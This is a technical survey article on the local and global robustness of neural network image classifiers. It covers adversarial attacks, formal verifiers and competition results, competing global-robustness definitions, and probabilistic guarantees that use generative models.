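# Global and local robustness of neural network classifiers: definitions, probabilistic guarantees and PAC learning

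## Local robustness, verifiers and generative models

The robustness of a neural network classifier is its ability to keep giving the right answer, or at least the same answer, when the input changes slightly. Interest grew after Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in 2013. These are images with changes, typically too small for a person to notice, that make an otherwise accurate classifier fail.

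A classifier is locally robust at an input if its answer stays the same (or stays correct) at every point within a small distance of that input. Global robustness extends this claim to a whole population of inputs. In 2019 Fijalkow and Gupta proposed a statistical way to establish global robustness, which is to draw inputs from a generative model, check local robustness at each, and bound the probability that it fails at a new one. This kind of guarantee closely resembles probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework, in which a learner must with high probability output a hypothesis whose error is small. Both the guarantee and the comparison depend on what one can establish at a single input.

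### Classifiers and balls

A classifier takes an image as a list x of numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 numbers, and a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072. The network computes one score per class from x, and its answer f(x) is the class with the highest score. The true label is c(x).

Local robustness depends on how distance is measured, and two measures are common. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single number. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ball of radius r around x contains every input at distance r or less from x. In two dimensions, the L2 ball is a disc and the L-infinity ball is a square.

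In high dimensions, L-infinity and L2 balls are very different sets. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 allows every value in a colour image to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Changing all 3,072 values of a 32×32 image by that much gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. An L2 ball of that radius also contains an image in which a single pixel has changed from black to white (a distance of √3, or about 1.73), which the L-infinity ball excludes.

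The local robustness of a linear classifier can be calculated by hand. Suppose a classifier has two input coordinates and chooses between two classes by the sign of the score w·x + b. With w = (3, −1), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the score is 2. A perturbation (Δ₁, Δ₂) changes the score by 3Δ₁ − Δ₂. If each coordinate may move by at most r, the worst perturbation lowers the first by r and raises the second by r, which reduces the score by 4r. The score reaches zero at r = 2/4 = 0.5, at the point (0.5, 1.5). Under an L2 limit of r, the worst perturbation is a step of length r in the direction opposite to w, which reduces the score by r‖w‖₂ = r√10. The score then reaches zero at r = 2/√10, about 0.63, at the point (0.4, 1.2).

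At radius 0.6, this classifier is locally robust at x in L2 but not in L-infinity, so a radius is only meaningful when the norm is given. The gap between the L2 and L-infinity distances to the boundary also widens with dimension. For a linear score with 3,072 weights of equal size, the L-infinity distance is about 55 times smaller than the L2 distance, which helps explain how a barely visible change to every pixel can change the classifier's answer.

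### Three versions of the local condition

There is some freedom in what "the answer stays right" means. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, list three conditions, each of which has to hold for every perturbed input x′ in the ball around x:

- f(x′) = c(x′): the perturbed input gets its own true label.
- f(x′) = c(x): the perturbed input gets the true label of the original.
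- f(x′) = f(x): the perturbed input gets the same prediction as the original.

The same-prediction condition is the easiest to check, because it needs no true labels, but also the easiest to satisfy trivially. A classifier that labels every image "cat" meets it at every input and every radius. If the prediction must instead match the true label of the original input x, that classifier fails on every image that isn't a cat. Because x lies in its own ball, this true-label condition holds exactly when the classifier is right about x and constant over the ball. A misclassified input fails it even at radius zero, so Li and colleagues take the ordinary error rate as the lowest failure rate a classifier can reach under it, compared with zero for the same-prediction condition.

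Requiring the classifier to predict each perturbed input's own true label differs from requiring the original input's label only if the true label changes somewhere inside the ball, as when a handwritten 4 shades into a 9. No classifier can then satisfy both conditions, because the first requires the prediction to change exactly where the true label does and the second allows no change. Li and colleagues note that measuring the first condition requires true labels everywhere in the neighbourhood. Nobody has these for images, so in practice people choose a radius small enough that the true label presumably stays the same, and the two conditions coincide.

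### Attacks and verifiers

A local robustness oracle is any procedure that reports how robust the classifier is at one input. It may answer yes or no for a given radius, or return r₀, the largest safe radius. The two kinds of output are nearly equivalent, because a classifier that is robust at some radius is robust at every smaller one. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes how to find r₀ from yes-or-no answers by repeatedly halving the search interval.

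An attack is an oracle that searches for a counterexample. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts at a point in the ball and computes which small change most helps a wrong class. It takes that step, moves back to the nearest point of the ball if the step went outside, and repeats, often from many starting points. Anyone can confirm a counterexample it finds by running the network once on that image, but a counterexample may still exist if the search fails. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of test problems whose designers planted counterexamples that this kind of search has trouble finding.

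A formal verifier tries to prove that the ball contains no counterexample. Most verifiers target ReLU networks, whose neurons each compute a weighted sum y of their inputs and output max(y, 0). A neuron is linear both when it is on (y > 0) and when it is off (y < 0), so if no neuron switches between the two inside the ball, the network is linear there and the calculation above applies. Verification is difficult when some neurons are on for some inputs in the ball and off for others.

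Weng and colleagues handle such a neuron by trapping its bend between two parallel lines. If y ranges from l (below zero) to u (above zero), then

u/(u − l) · y ≤ max(y, 0) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l).

Bounding each neuron separately with straight lines is fast but loses information. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.2 + max(x, 0) − max(x, 0), where the two identical terms come from separate neurons and x ranges from −1 to 1. The terms cancel, so the lead is always 0.2 and the network is robust. But the verifier replaces the added term with its lower line, 0.5x, and the subtracted term with its upper line, 0.5(x + 1). The resulting lower bound on the lead is −0.3, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

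Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. For x ≥ 0 both neurons are exactly linear, for x ≤ 0 both are off, and in either case the lead is 0.2. This method, called branch and bound, is the core of the best current verifiers. But each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) state in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that the computation needed for exact verification is exponential in the number of such neurons.

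An incomplete verifier stops after computing bounds and may answer "unknown" for a ball that is robust. A complete verifier keeps splitting until it has a proof or a counterexample. This is guaranteed only "given enough time", as one tool description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) puts it, so a complete verifier can also return "unknown" when it reaches a time limit.

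Formal verification gives lower bounds on robustness, and attacks give upper bounds (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*). If a verifier certifies radius 0.02 and an attack succeeds at 0.05, r₀ lies between the two. On small networks, where they could compare against exact values, Weng and colleagues found that r₀ was two to three times their certified radius, and that their method ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact one.

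### How hard exact verification is

Guy Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network, which means deciding whether some permitted input leads to a specified output, is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired gaps in the original proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with just one layer.

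One of the problem sets in VNN-COMP turns logical formulas into ReLU networks, each with one hidden layer and one input per variable. Each input ranges from 0 to 1, so the input region is an L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the midpoint. One of the outputs turns positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. The network can produce a specified pair of outputs exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was always fast would therefore quickly determine whether such formulas have solutions, which is the textbook example of an NP-complete problem.

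Even approximating the radius is hard in general. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is roughly 9. Their theorem covers the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to the input.

These are worst-case results, and the networks people train have turned out to be easier to verify. In 2017, a single query on a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons could take a few hours, according to Weng and colleagues. At VNN-COMP 2026, three tools answered all 186 queries on 45 networks of that size, which give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft, within the limit of 116 seconds per query.

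Image classifiers are harder to verify. On two networks for the CIFAR-100 image set, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 queries within 100 seconds each, 127 by proof and 33 by counterexample. The proposers had removed the images that a simple method could verify, so the 80% measures the tool's performance on difficult cases and doesn't estimate how robust the networks are. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and around 70,000 parameters because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. The competition also includes 18 queries on a network with 138 million parameters, and some of these queries perturb a single pixel.

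Timeouts can leave a comparison between networks inconclusive, even with a long time limit. Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with an L-infinity radius of 2/255 and up to 1,000 seconds per image. One network classified 83.54% of the images correctly. The verifier certified 66.04% and ran out of time on 6.58%, so the network is both correct and robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of the images. For a wider version of the same network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%, so either network could be more robust.

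Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Many of the proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network uses rounded numbers, so its behaviour may differ from what was proved in cases very close to the boundary. A statistical guarantee that assumes a perfect oracle therefore relies on an idealisation, though a fairly good one for small networks.

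### Generative models

A generative model is a program or network G that turns random noise z into an input G(z), such as an image. The noise z comes from a fixed distribution, for example a handful of independent Gaussian values, and each new draw gives a new image. G therefore defines a probability distribution over images that anyone can sample as often as they like without collecting or labelling photographs.

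One of the VNN-COMP problem sets includes a generator that produces camera images of a road with a vehicle ahead. It takes five numbers as input: four noise values that control the surroundings and a fifth that sets the distance to the vehicle. Its makers trained it as a generative adversarial network, in which a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones while the generator learns to produce images that the second network mistakes for real. Because the generator has only five inputs and even the smaller images have 32 × 32 pixels, all the images a fixed generator can produce lie on a surface of at most five dimensions inside a space of a thousand or more.

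Li and colleagues use a different kind of generator, a probabilistic program that composes handwritten characters from a hierarchy of random choices, with probabilities fitted to examples. The program takes the character's class as an argument, so each image comes with a label. This label provides the c(x) needed in the correctness conditions, as long as the program actually draws the requested character.

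With a generator G, one can perturb the image G(z), as in all the definitions above, or perturb the noise z and map the result to an image with G. A limit on the change to z is called a noise radius, and it has no fixed conversion to a radius in image space.

### Beyond the test set

The usual way to report robustness is to run an oracle on every image in a test set and give the share that passes. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen explain that designers would like to know about all relevant balls, but use the balls around test images because nobody has a formal description of which balls are relevant. They add that this gives no guarantee for unchecked balls.

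Their own measurements show that the checked balls cover little of the input space. In the MNIST test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, the two closest images are 0.33 apart in L-infinity distance, and most images are much further from their nearest neighbour. Verifiers typically use far smaller radii. At a radius of 0.1, the balls around the test images do not touch, so none contains a second test image. A classifier could be certified on every ball and still misclassify the next digit someone writes. Any conclusion about that digit needs either a proof that extends beyond the checked balls or an assumption about the distribution that produced both the test images and the new one.

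## Global robustness as a claim about every input

One way to cover the next digit someone writes is to drop the test set and require local robustness at every possible input. With a fixed radius r, the requirement is:

for all inputs x and y, if ‖x − y‖ ≤ r, then f(x) = f(y).

Only a classifier that gives every input the same answer can meet it.

### Why the obvious definition fails

If f meets the requirement, then f is constant. For any two images a and b, the straight line between them stays in the input space, because a blend of two images is itself an image with values between 0 and 1. Finitely many points divide this line into steps of length at most r, and f gives the same answer at both ends of each step. Therefore f(a) = f(b).

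No two images are more than 1 apart in L-infinity distance, so at r = 0.1, ten steps are enough to get from any handwritten 3 to any handwritten 8. A useful classifier has to change its answer during at least one of these steps, and the inputs before and after that step violate the requirement.

The same holds on any connected space, meaning one that cannot be divided into two non-empty open sets. A set is open if every point in it has a small ball around it that also lies in the set. If f is locally robust everywhere, the inputs it labels "3" form an open set, and so do the inputs it labels anything else, so one of the two sets must be empty. This proof works even if the radius varies from input to input, as long as it is always above zero. Digital images have only 256 brightness levels, but steps of 1/255 still connect any two of them, so a classifier that is locally robust at every image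 with an L-infinity radius of 1/255 or more must give them all the same label.

A workable definition therefore has to tolerate some change near the boundaries between classes.

### Abstaining near a boundary

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, let the classifier return an extra answer, ⊥, which means that it abstains. Their definition is:

for all x and y, if ‖x − y‖ ≤ r, then f(x) = f(y), or f(x) = ⊥, or f(y) = ⊥.

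The classifier sign(x), which labels a single number x as positive or negative, is not globally robust for r = 0.1, because 0.01 and −0.01 are less than 0.1 apart but get different labels. If the classifier abstains whenever |x| ≤ 0.05, every input it labels positive is above 0.05 and every input it labels negative is below −0.05. Inputs with different labels are then more than 0.1 apart, so the classifier satisfies the definition.

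An attacker who can move x by 0.1 can still turn an answer into an abstention, for example by moving x from 0.12 to 0.02, but can't turn "positive" into "negative".

The strip of abstention is 0.1 wide, so it extends r/2 to each side of the boundary. A margin of r/2 is enough in general. If a classifier answers only where its original version is locally robust at radius r/2, two inputs at distance r or less can't get different answers, because their midpoint would lie within r/2 of both and the original classifier would have to give it both labels. However, an answer certifies the original classifier's local robustness only at radius r/2, not r. At x = 0.06, the modified classifier answers "positive", although moving x by 0.06 can change the answer of plain sign(x). To certify local robustness at radius 0.1 wherever it answers, the classifier would have to abstain for all |x| ≤ 0.1.

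For a neural network, nobody knows the distance to the boundary in advance. Leino and colleagues bound it with Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant Kᵢ limits how much the score sᵢ of class i can change per unit of distance in the input. Over a distance of r/2, the winning score sⱼ can fall by at most Kⱼ·r/2 while a rival's rises by at most Kᵢ·r/2. The network therefore answers j only if

sⱼ(x) > sᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·r/2 for every other class i,

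and otherwise abstains. With scores x and −x, both constants are 1, and the condition for "positive" becomes x > −x + 0.1, or x > 0.05, as above.

To get a constant for the whole network, Leino and colleagues multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. They need to compute this product only once, after which certifying an answer takes almost no computation beyond running the network. On ordinary networks, the product tends to be so large that the network would abstain nearly everywhere. They therefore train the network with the extra output in place and count every abstention on a training image as an error, which discourages scores that change sharply with the input. On MNIST, their network gave a correct and certified answer on 63% of images at an L2 radius of 1.58.

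A classifier that always abstains also meets the definition, so the guarantee means little without the abstention rate on real inputs. Abstaining is also sometimes unnecessary, as when a satellite photo shows both a highway and a pasture and either label is defensible. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, certify a set of labels in such cases. An input is certified if, for some k up to a chosen limit, the k highest-scoring classes are the same set throughout the ball around it. The designer can also list which classes may share a set. The classifier then needs no strip of abstention between two classes in the same set, which lowered the abstention rate on problems with many similar classes.

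### Requiring robustness only where confidence is high

Classifiers usually use the softmax function to convert their scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It gives class i the value exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all classes j. The prediction confidence conf(x) is the largest of these values. On a decision boundary, two classes share the largest value, so the confidence is at most 0.5.

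Anagha Athavale and colleagues used this to avoid the collapse in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024). For a threshold τ, they require that

for all x and y, if ‖x − y‖ ≤ r and conf(x) > τ, then f(x) = f(y).

So confidence may not exceed τ within distance r of a boundary. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) calls this the asymmetric definition and argues that it is often too strict. Suppose a network labels a photo "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. If the system sends every answer below 80% confidence to a person, the change does little harm. The paper's symmetric definition adds the condition conf(y) > τ, so a violation requires two conflicting answers that are both confident. This is the abstention definition for a classifier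 that abstains whenever its confidence is τ or less.

The symmetric definition can hold at twice the radius of the asymmetric one. With two classes and scores x and 0, confidence exceeds 0.75 when |x| is above ln 3, about 1.10. At τ = 0.75, the asymmetric definition therefore holds for radii up to 1.10, and the symmetric one for radii up to 2.20. At r = 1.5, the asymmetric definition fails because an attacker can move x from 1.1 to −0.4, changing a confident answer to a different one with 60% confidence. The symmetric definition still holds because the second answer is below the confidence threshold.

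Raising τ never makes either definition harder to satisfy, so it makes sense to look for the lowest threshold that works. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024), Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen do this with a tool called VHAGaR, which expresses the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The tool narrows the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the threshold, so a user can stop it early and still have a range that contains it. Others have relaxed the confidence-threshold definition to a probabilistic claim, which may fail on a small share of inputs.

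All these definitions share a weakness, which is that they rely on the network's own confidence scores. Dividing every score by 100 before it is converted to a confidence changes none of the network's answers, but it pulls every confidence towards an even split between the classes. Confidence may then never exceed τ, and the network satisfies the definition without having to be robust anywhere. Multiplying the scores by 100 instead pushes confidence close to 1 almost up to the decision boundary. A guarantee at τ = 0.9 can therefore mean very different things for two networks. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge the risk of empty guarantees and looked for an input above the threshold in each of their test cases. They found one for every network except the collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu.

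### Bounding the change in scores

A third kind of definition doesn't mention the predicted class. It limits how far each score can move:

for all x and y, if ‖x − y‖ ≤ r, then |sᵢ(x) − sᵢ(y)| ≤ m.

Guy Katz and colleagues used a definition of this form in 2017, and *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which presents the tool GROCET, also uses one. The definition avoids the collapse because scores can change gradually. Ten steps between a 3 and an 8 may move each score by up to 10m, which is enough to change which class scores highest if m is not too small.

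When the output is a control signal, such as the acceleration of a car, a bound on its change is directly useful. For a classifier, the bound matters relative to the winning class's lead over the runner-up. If a perturbation of size at most r can change each class score by at most m, it can lower the winner's score by m and raise a rival's by m, so the predicted class cannot change if its lead exceeds 2m. Once m is known, checking this condition for a new input takes one run of the network.

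The guarantee is more useful the smaller m is. On an MNIST network with 1,416 neurons and an L-infinity radius of 2/255, GROCET took 0.3 hours to prove that one of the scores never changes by more than 0.446. An attack found a change of 0.347, so the bound is fairly tight. On a CIFAR-10 network with 10,816 neurons, at a radius of only 0.001, GROCET ran for 28 hours and proved a bound of 848, while the largest change an attack found was 1.136. The true maximum may be close to that, but certifying an answer from the proved bounds would require its score to lead by about 1,700.

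Wang and colleagues also trained a network of the same design with the bound as a penalty. This lowered the bound from 848 to 56, but accuracy on new images fell from 75.6% to 69.4%. They suspect that the second network overfitted, because its accuracy on the training images was much higher.

### Running two copies of the network

One perturbed input is enough to refute local robustness at a known input, but refuting any of the global definitions takes a pair of inputs, neither of which is known in advance. Global robustness is therefore a 2-safety property, meaning that a violation consists of two runs of the same program.

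The usual way to verify a global robustness claim is to make two copies of the network with identical weights. The first copy receives x and the second receives y, where both lie in the input space and differ by at most r. The verifier then checks whether the copies can give conflicting outputs, such as different classes with confidence above τ. Because the two copies together form one larger network, an ordinary verifier can in principle do this.

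Doubling the network can square the number of cases a verifier must check. Splitting on n undecided neurons produces up to 2ⁿ cases, so two copies can produce 2²ⁿ, and a million cases become a trillion. There are also more undecided neurons, because x can be anywhere in the input space instead of in one small ball. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pair of copies with 2,068 neurons in total had an average of 17 undecided neurons when perturbations could affect an eighth of the input values, and 406 when they could affect all of them. An incomplete verifier avoids this growth in cases, but its bounds become looser.

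Much of the lost precision comes from treating the copies separately. Athavale and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

If each input can change by up to 0.1, the largest possible difference between the two outputs is 0.2. A standard verifier that bounds one copy at a time finds an output range of 0 to 3, which only guarantees that the two outputs differ by at most 3.

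Newer tools get a tighter bound by tracking the difference between the two inputs through the network. If the inputs change by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the output of the first neuron changes by exactly Δ₁ + Δ₂, because that neuron is always on. The input of the second neuron changes by Δ = Δ₁ − Δ₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU neuron never enlarges a change or reverses its direction, so the second neuron's output changes by some amount between 0 and Δ. The tightest linear upper bound on this amount over that range is 0.5(Δ + 0.2). Adding the changes from both neurons gives a total of at most 1.5Δ₁ + 0.5Δ₂ + 0.1, which is at most 0.3.

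Splitting on the sign of Δ closes the remaining gap. If Δ is positive, the second neuron adds at most Δ, so the total is at most 2Δ₁ ≤ 0.2. If Δ is negative, the second neuron adds nothing, so the total is at most Δ₁ + Δ₂ ≤ 0.2. The change from (0.5, 0) to (0.6, 0) reaches 0.2, so the bound is exact.

In larger networks, splitting on differences need not lead to an exact answer. Even when Δ is known to be positive, the neuron's output may change by the full Δ, by nothing, or by something in between, depending on whether the neuron is on. Both GROCET and SABRE, the tool by Fukuda and colleagues, split on differences. SABRE is therefore incomplete and may fail to prove some true claims however long it runs.

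Splitting the input space has a pitfall too. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 in half, check pairs within each half, and the pair 0.49 and 0.51 never comes up. TwoSafe, the tool by Athavale and colleagues, avoids this by writing the two inputs as a shared part plus separate small parts. For an interval from 0 to 1 and r = 0.1, it sets

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ and y = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃,

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ each range from −1 to 1. These formulas produce exactly the pairs in the interval that differ by at most 0.1. If TwoSafe splits on the sign of e₁, one case covers inputs from 0 to 0.55 and the other covers inputs from 0.45 to 1. The overlap catches every pair that straddles the middle.

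### What the 2026 verifiers can do

The 2024 tool by Athavale and her colleagues verified global robustness under the confidence-threshold definition only on networks with up to 15 ReLU neurons. In June 2026, TwoSafe raised this to 500 neurons. The table shows results for an L-infinity radius of 0.001, one confidence threshold per network and a time limit of two hours.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU neurons | τ | 2024 tool, asymmetric | TwoSafe, asymmetric | TwoSafe, symmetric |
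|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school (predicts bar exam results) | 4 | 7 | 0.6 | proved, 2.2 s | proved, 1.3 s | proved, 2.0 s |
| LHC (classifies particles at CERN) | 16 | 80 | 0.9 | false counterexample | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 300 | 0.7 | timeout | proved, 6,742 s | proved, 6,355 s |
| HAR (recognises activities from sensors) | 561 | 500 | 0.6 | out of memory | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |

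The older tool's false counterexamples come from a coarse approximation of softmax, whose error can reach 0.40 with five classes.

A network's size is a poor guide here to how hard it is to verify. TwoSafe handled HAR, the largest network, in seconds and without splitting, whereas ACAS Xu needed up to 168,798 splits. This may be partly because HAR was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to help with other verification problems. ACAS Xu is also much deeper, with six hidden layers.

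The ACAS Xu result is weaker than it looks in the table. It covers only a box that confines three of the five inputs to narrow intervals, the widest about 0.08 long on a scale from −1 to 1. Nobody found an input in that box above the threshold, so the guarantee may be vacuous. The HAR result covers the whole input space and isn't vacuous, but its radius is small. At r = 0.01, or 1/200 of each sensor's range, TwoSafe proved that the network satisfies the symmetric definition for τ = 0.9 and found a real counterexample for τ = 0.6. It timed out at τ = 0.7 and 0.8.

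SABRE, published in August 2026, is designed for the score-difference definition. Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 problems, using networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons and time limits between seven minutes and two hours. RaVeN, an earlier tool that tracks differences but doesn't split problems into cases, settled 115 of them. SABRE settled another 204, for a total of 319, or 39%. Two versions that instead split on individual neurons, as local verifiers do, each settled fewer than 100 beyond RaVeN's 115.

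SABRE's advantage did not extend to CIFAR-10, where splitting on individual neurons settled more problems (28 or 31, against 23 for SABRE), mainly at the smallest radius. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the large number of undecided neurons in that network, because of which each split on a difference has little effect.

SABRE handles larger networks than TwoSafe, but it doesn't necessarily prove more, because the "input space" in the image problems is a small box around a single photograph. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, the box lets each pixel change by at most 2/256 to 12/256, depending on the problem, and the claim covers pairs of images inside the box that differ by at most 1/256 to 3/256 per pixel. This goes beyond local robustness, because neither image in the pair is fixed, but it doesn't cover images outside the box. No image classifier in either paper has a guarantee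 that covers all images.

### Inputs that nobody will submit

Requiring robustness on every input makes sense for a collision-avoidance network, because its few inputs describe the state of the aircraft and a large share of their combinations could occur in flight. It makes less sense for an image classifier. There are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible greyscale images of MNIST size, and almost all of them look like static, so even a verifier that could cover every image would mostly be covering static.

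The definitions above cover every input, including those that look nothing like real data. If a classifier confidently labels one patch of static "3" and a nearly identical patch "8", it isn't globally robust, even if it never fails on anything resembling handwriting. A verifier that searches the whole space may well return such a pair, which gives no information about how the classifier treats real digits. Leino and colleagues say that ideally a classifier would abstain only on inputs unlike real data, but their definition doesn't distinguish these inputs from any others.

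The argument that a globally robust classifier must be constant also relies on unrealistic images. The ten steps from a 3 to an 8 pass through images of the two digits superimposed, which nobody would write. If the population excludes those images, a classifier could be robust at every remaining input and still tell the digits apart. Restricting the claim to realistic inputs might therefore make it both more relevant and easier to satisfy.

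## Global robustness over the inputs of a generative model

In 2019 Fijalkow and Gupta restricted the global robustness claim to images that a generative model can produce, and allowed it to fail on a small share of them. A classifier's behavior on random noise therefore matters only if the generator can produce such noise.

### One generator for each class

The construction uses a separate generator for each class. For handwritten digits, G₃ turns random noise z into images of a 3. Every image from Gᵢ comes with the label i. Feeding the output of Gᵢ into the classifier f produces a larger network that maps z to a class.

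Global correctness limits how often this larger network is wrong. With tolerance α, it requires that for every class i

P[f(Gᵢ(z)) ≠ i] ≤ α,

where the probability is over the random draw of z. This is an ordinary error rate, except that the images come from a generator instead of a test set. Anyone can estimate it by drawing noise and counting the errors.

Global robustness adds a noise radius s. It requires that for every class i

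P[some z′ with ‖z − z′‖ ≤ s has f(Gᵢ(z′)) ≠ i] ≤ α.

(Fijalkow and Gupta write δ for the tolerance.) A draw of z now counts as a failure if any noise vector within distance s of it leads to a wrong answer, even if z itself doesn't. At s = 0 the two definitions are the same.

As a toy example, suppose the generator for the digit 1 takes a single Gaussian noise value z and draws a stroke that leans 10z degrees to the right. The classifier labels the stroke a 7 if it leans more than 22.87 degrees, so it is wrong when z exceeds 2.287, which happens 1.11% of the time. At a noise radius of 0.5, every z above 1.787 fails because adding 0.5 can push it past 2.287, and the failure rate rises to 3.7%. At a noise radius of 1, the failure rate is 9.9%.

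The distance in the definition is between noise vectors, not images. A noise radius of 0.5 lets the stroke lean 5 degrees further, which moves most of its ink and changes many pixels completely. But it doesn't allow the faint speckle of an ordinary adversarial example unless the generator can produce it. A classifier can therefore be globally robust in this sense and still fail under tiny pixel changes.

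Using one generator per class also avoids the problem with the definition over all inputs, where a chain of small steps connects every 3 to every 8. A single continuous generator for all ten digits would have the same problem, because a straight line connects the noise vectors behind a 3 and an 8, and the classifier has to change its answer somewhere along it. With separate generators, z and z′ go into the same generator, so no perturbation is supposed to turn a 3 into an 8. A classifier that correctly labels everything the ten generators can produce meets the definition with α = 0 at every noise radius.

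### What the generators have to get right

The definitions assume that the generators produce images that look real, show the requested class, and together cover the variety of real inputs. They also assume that nearby noise vectors give similar images, because otherwise a small ball in noise space doesn't correspond to a small change in the image.

For the first assumption, Fijalkow and Gupta had five people rate 100 generated images, and they report that 96 were identified correctly. (The subgroups they list, of 63, 26 and 8 images, add up to 97, so at least one of the figures is slightly off.) If 4 images in 100 don't show the right digit, even a perfect classifier will seem to make errors on them. The sample is also too small to estimate this share precisely, since 4 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 1% to 10%.

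For the third assumption, they took a random walk in noise space, which means changing z by many small random steps and looking at the image after each one. They also tracked the classifier's confidence score. A walk like this can show that images usually change gradually, but it can't rule out rare jumps, and the worst point in a ball might be the result of one.

Neither test is a good measure of variety in the generator's images. A generator that produced the same perfect image of a 3 every time would get full marks from the raters, and its random walk would be as smooth as possible. A classifier could be globally correct with respect to that generator after learning that one image.

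### Accuracy on generated digits

The main experiment compared several networks trained on MNIST, all of which were more than 99% accurate on the test set. On images from an augmented generator, their accuracy was between 92.8% and 97.7%. Augmentation usually means adding altered copies of training images, such as slightly rotated or shifted digits, so the generated images may simply have been harder to classify than the test images.

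If the generator produced bad images at the rate the five raters found, those images could also account for a large part of the networks' 2.3% to 7.2% error rates. The generator is less likely to explain the differences between networks, because they were all tested on the same one. Networks that performed almost equally on the test set differed by a factor of three in how often they misclassified generated digits.

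A score of this kind might depend on the particular images used to train the generator. Fijalkow and Gupta therefore trained two generators on disjoint sets of images and compared them. This is a sensible check for a generator that has memorised its training data, but it can't detect a gap that both generators share. For example, if no one in the original collection crossed their sevens, neither half of the data contains a crossed seven, and the scores from the two generators can match perfectly even if the classifier has never been given one.

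### Realistic adversarial examples

One can also use the combined network to search for errors directly. An ordinary adversarial example is a real image plus carefully chosen pixel changes that no pen or camera would produce. Searching over z instead gives an image that the generator can produce. If the generator is good, someone might really submit such an image, and Fijalkow and Gupta call it a realistic adversarial example.

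They searched for such examples in two ways. A black-box search uses only the classifier's outputs, trying different noise vectors and keeping those that lower the classifier's confidence in the right class. A white-box search also uses the weights. The generator is itself a network, so projected gradient descent works on z just as it does on pixels.

*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already searched the inputs of a generative model for adversarial examples. It starts from a given classifier input and uses a second network, an inverter, to find a noise vector from which the generative model roughly reproduces that input. The algorithm then tries random noise vectors a small distance from that one. If none of them changes the classifier's answer, it tries again slightly further out. It returns the closest one that changes the answer.

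Song, Kushman and Shu (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated adversarial images from scratch instead of perturbing existing ones. They fixed a class and searched a generator's noise space for images that are likely under the generator but that the classifier mislabels. Human evaluators confirmed that the images showed the intended class. The examples got past networks with strong adversarial training and even past certified defences. This doesn't contradict the certificates, which cover small balls around particular images, because an image generated from scratch will usually lie outside all of those balls.

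The more recent *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) searches the same space differently, evolving a population of noise vectors to find diverse errors.

The human check is essential because when a classifier labels an image from the generator for 1s as a 7, the image may really look like a 7. In that case, the generator is wrong and the classifier is right. Even a genuine example shows only that an error exists. This refutes a claim with α = 0, but not one with a tolerance of 1%, because a directed search doesn't measure how common errors are.

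### The measurement that is missing

Fijalkow and Gupta never measured global robustness itself. All their accuracy figures are for s = 0, which is global correctness.

Measuring a failure rate at a positive noise radius s is difficult because one has to decide, for each random z, whether any point within distance s of z leads to an error. Sampling random points in this ball is unreliable when z has many dimensions. With 100 dimensions, an error region with a flat boundary halfway between the centre and the edge of an L2 ball takes up less than a ten-millionth of the ball's volume, so thousands of random points would almost certainly miss it. A reliable answer requires a formal verifier that can handle the generator and the classifier together, which Fijalkow and Gupta considered out of reach.

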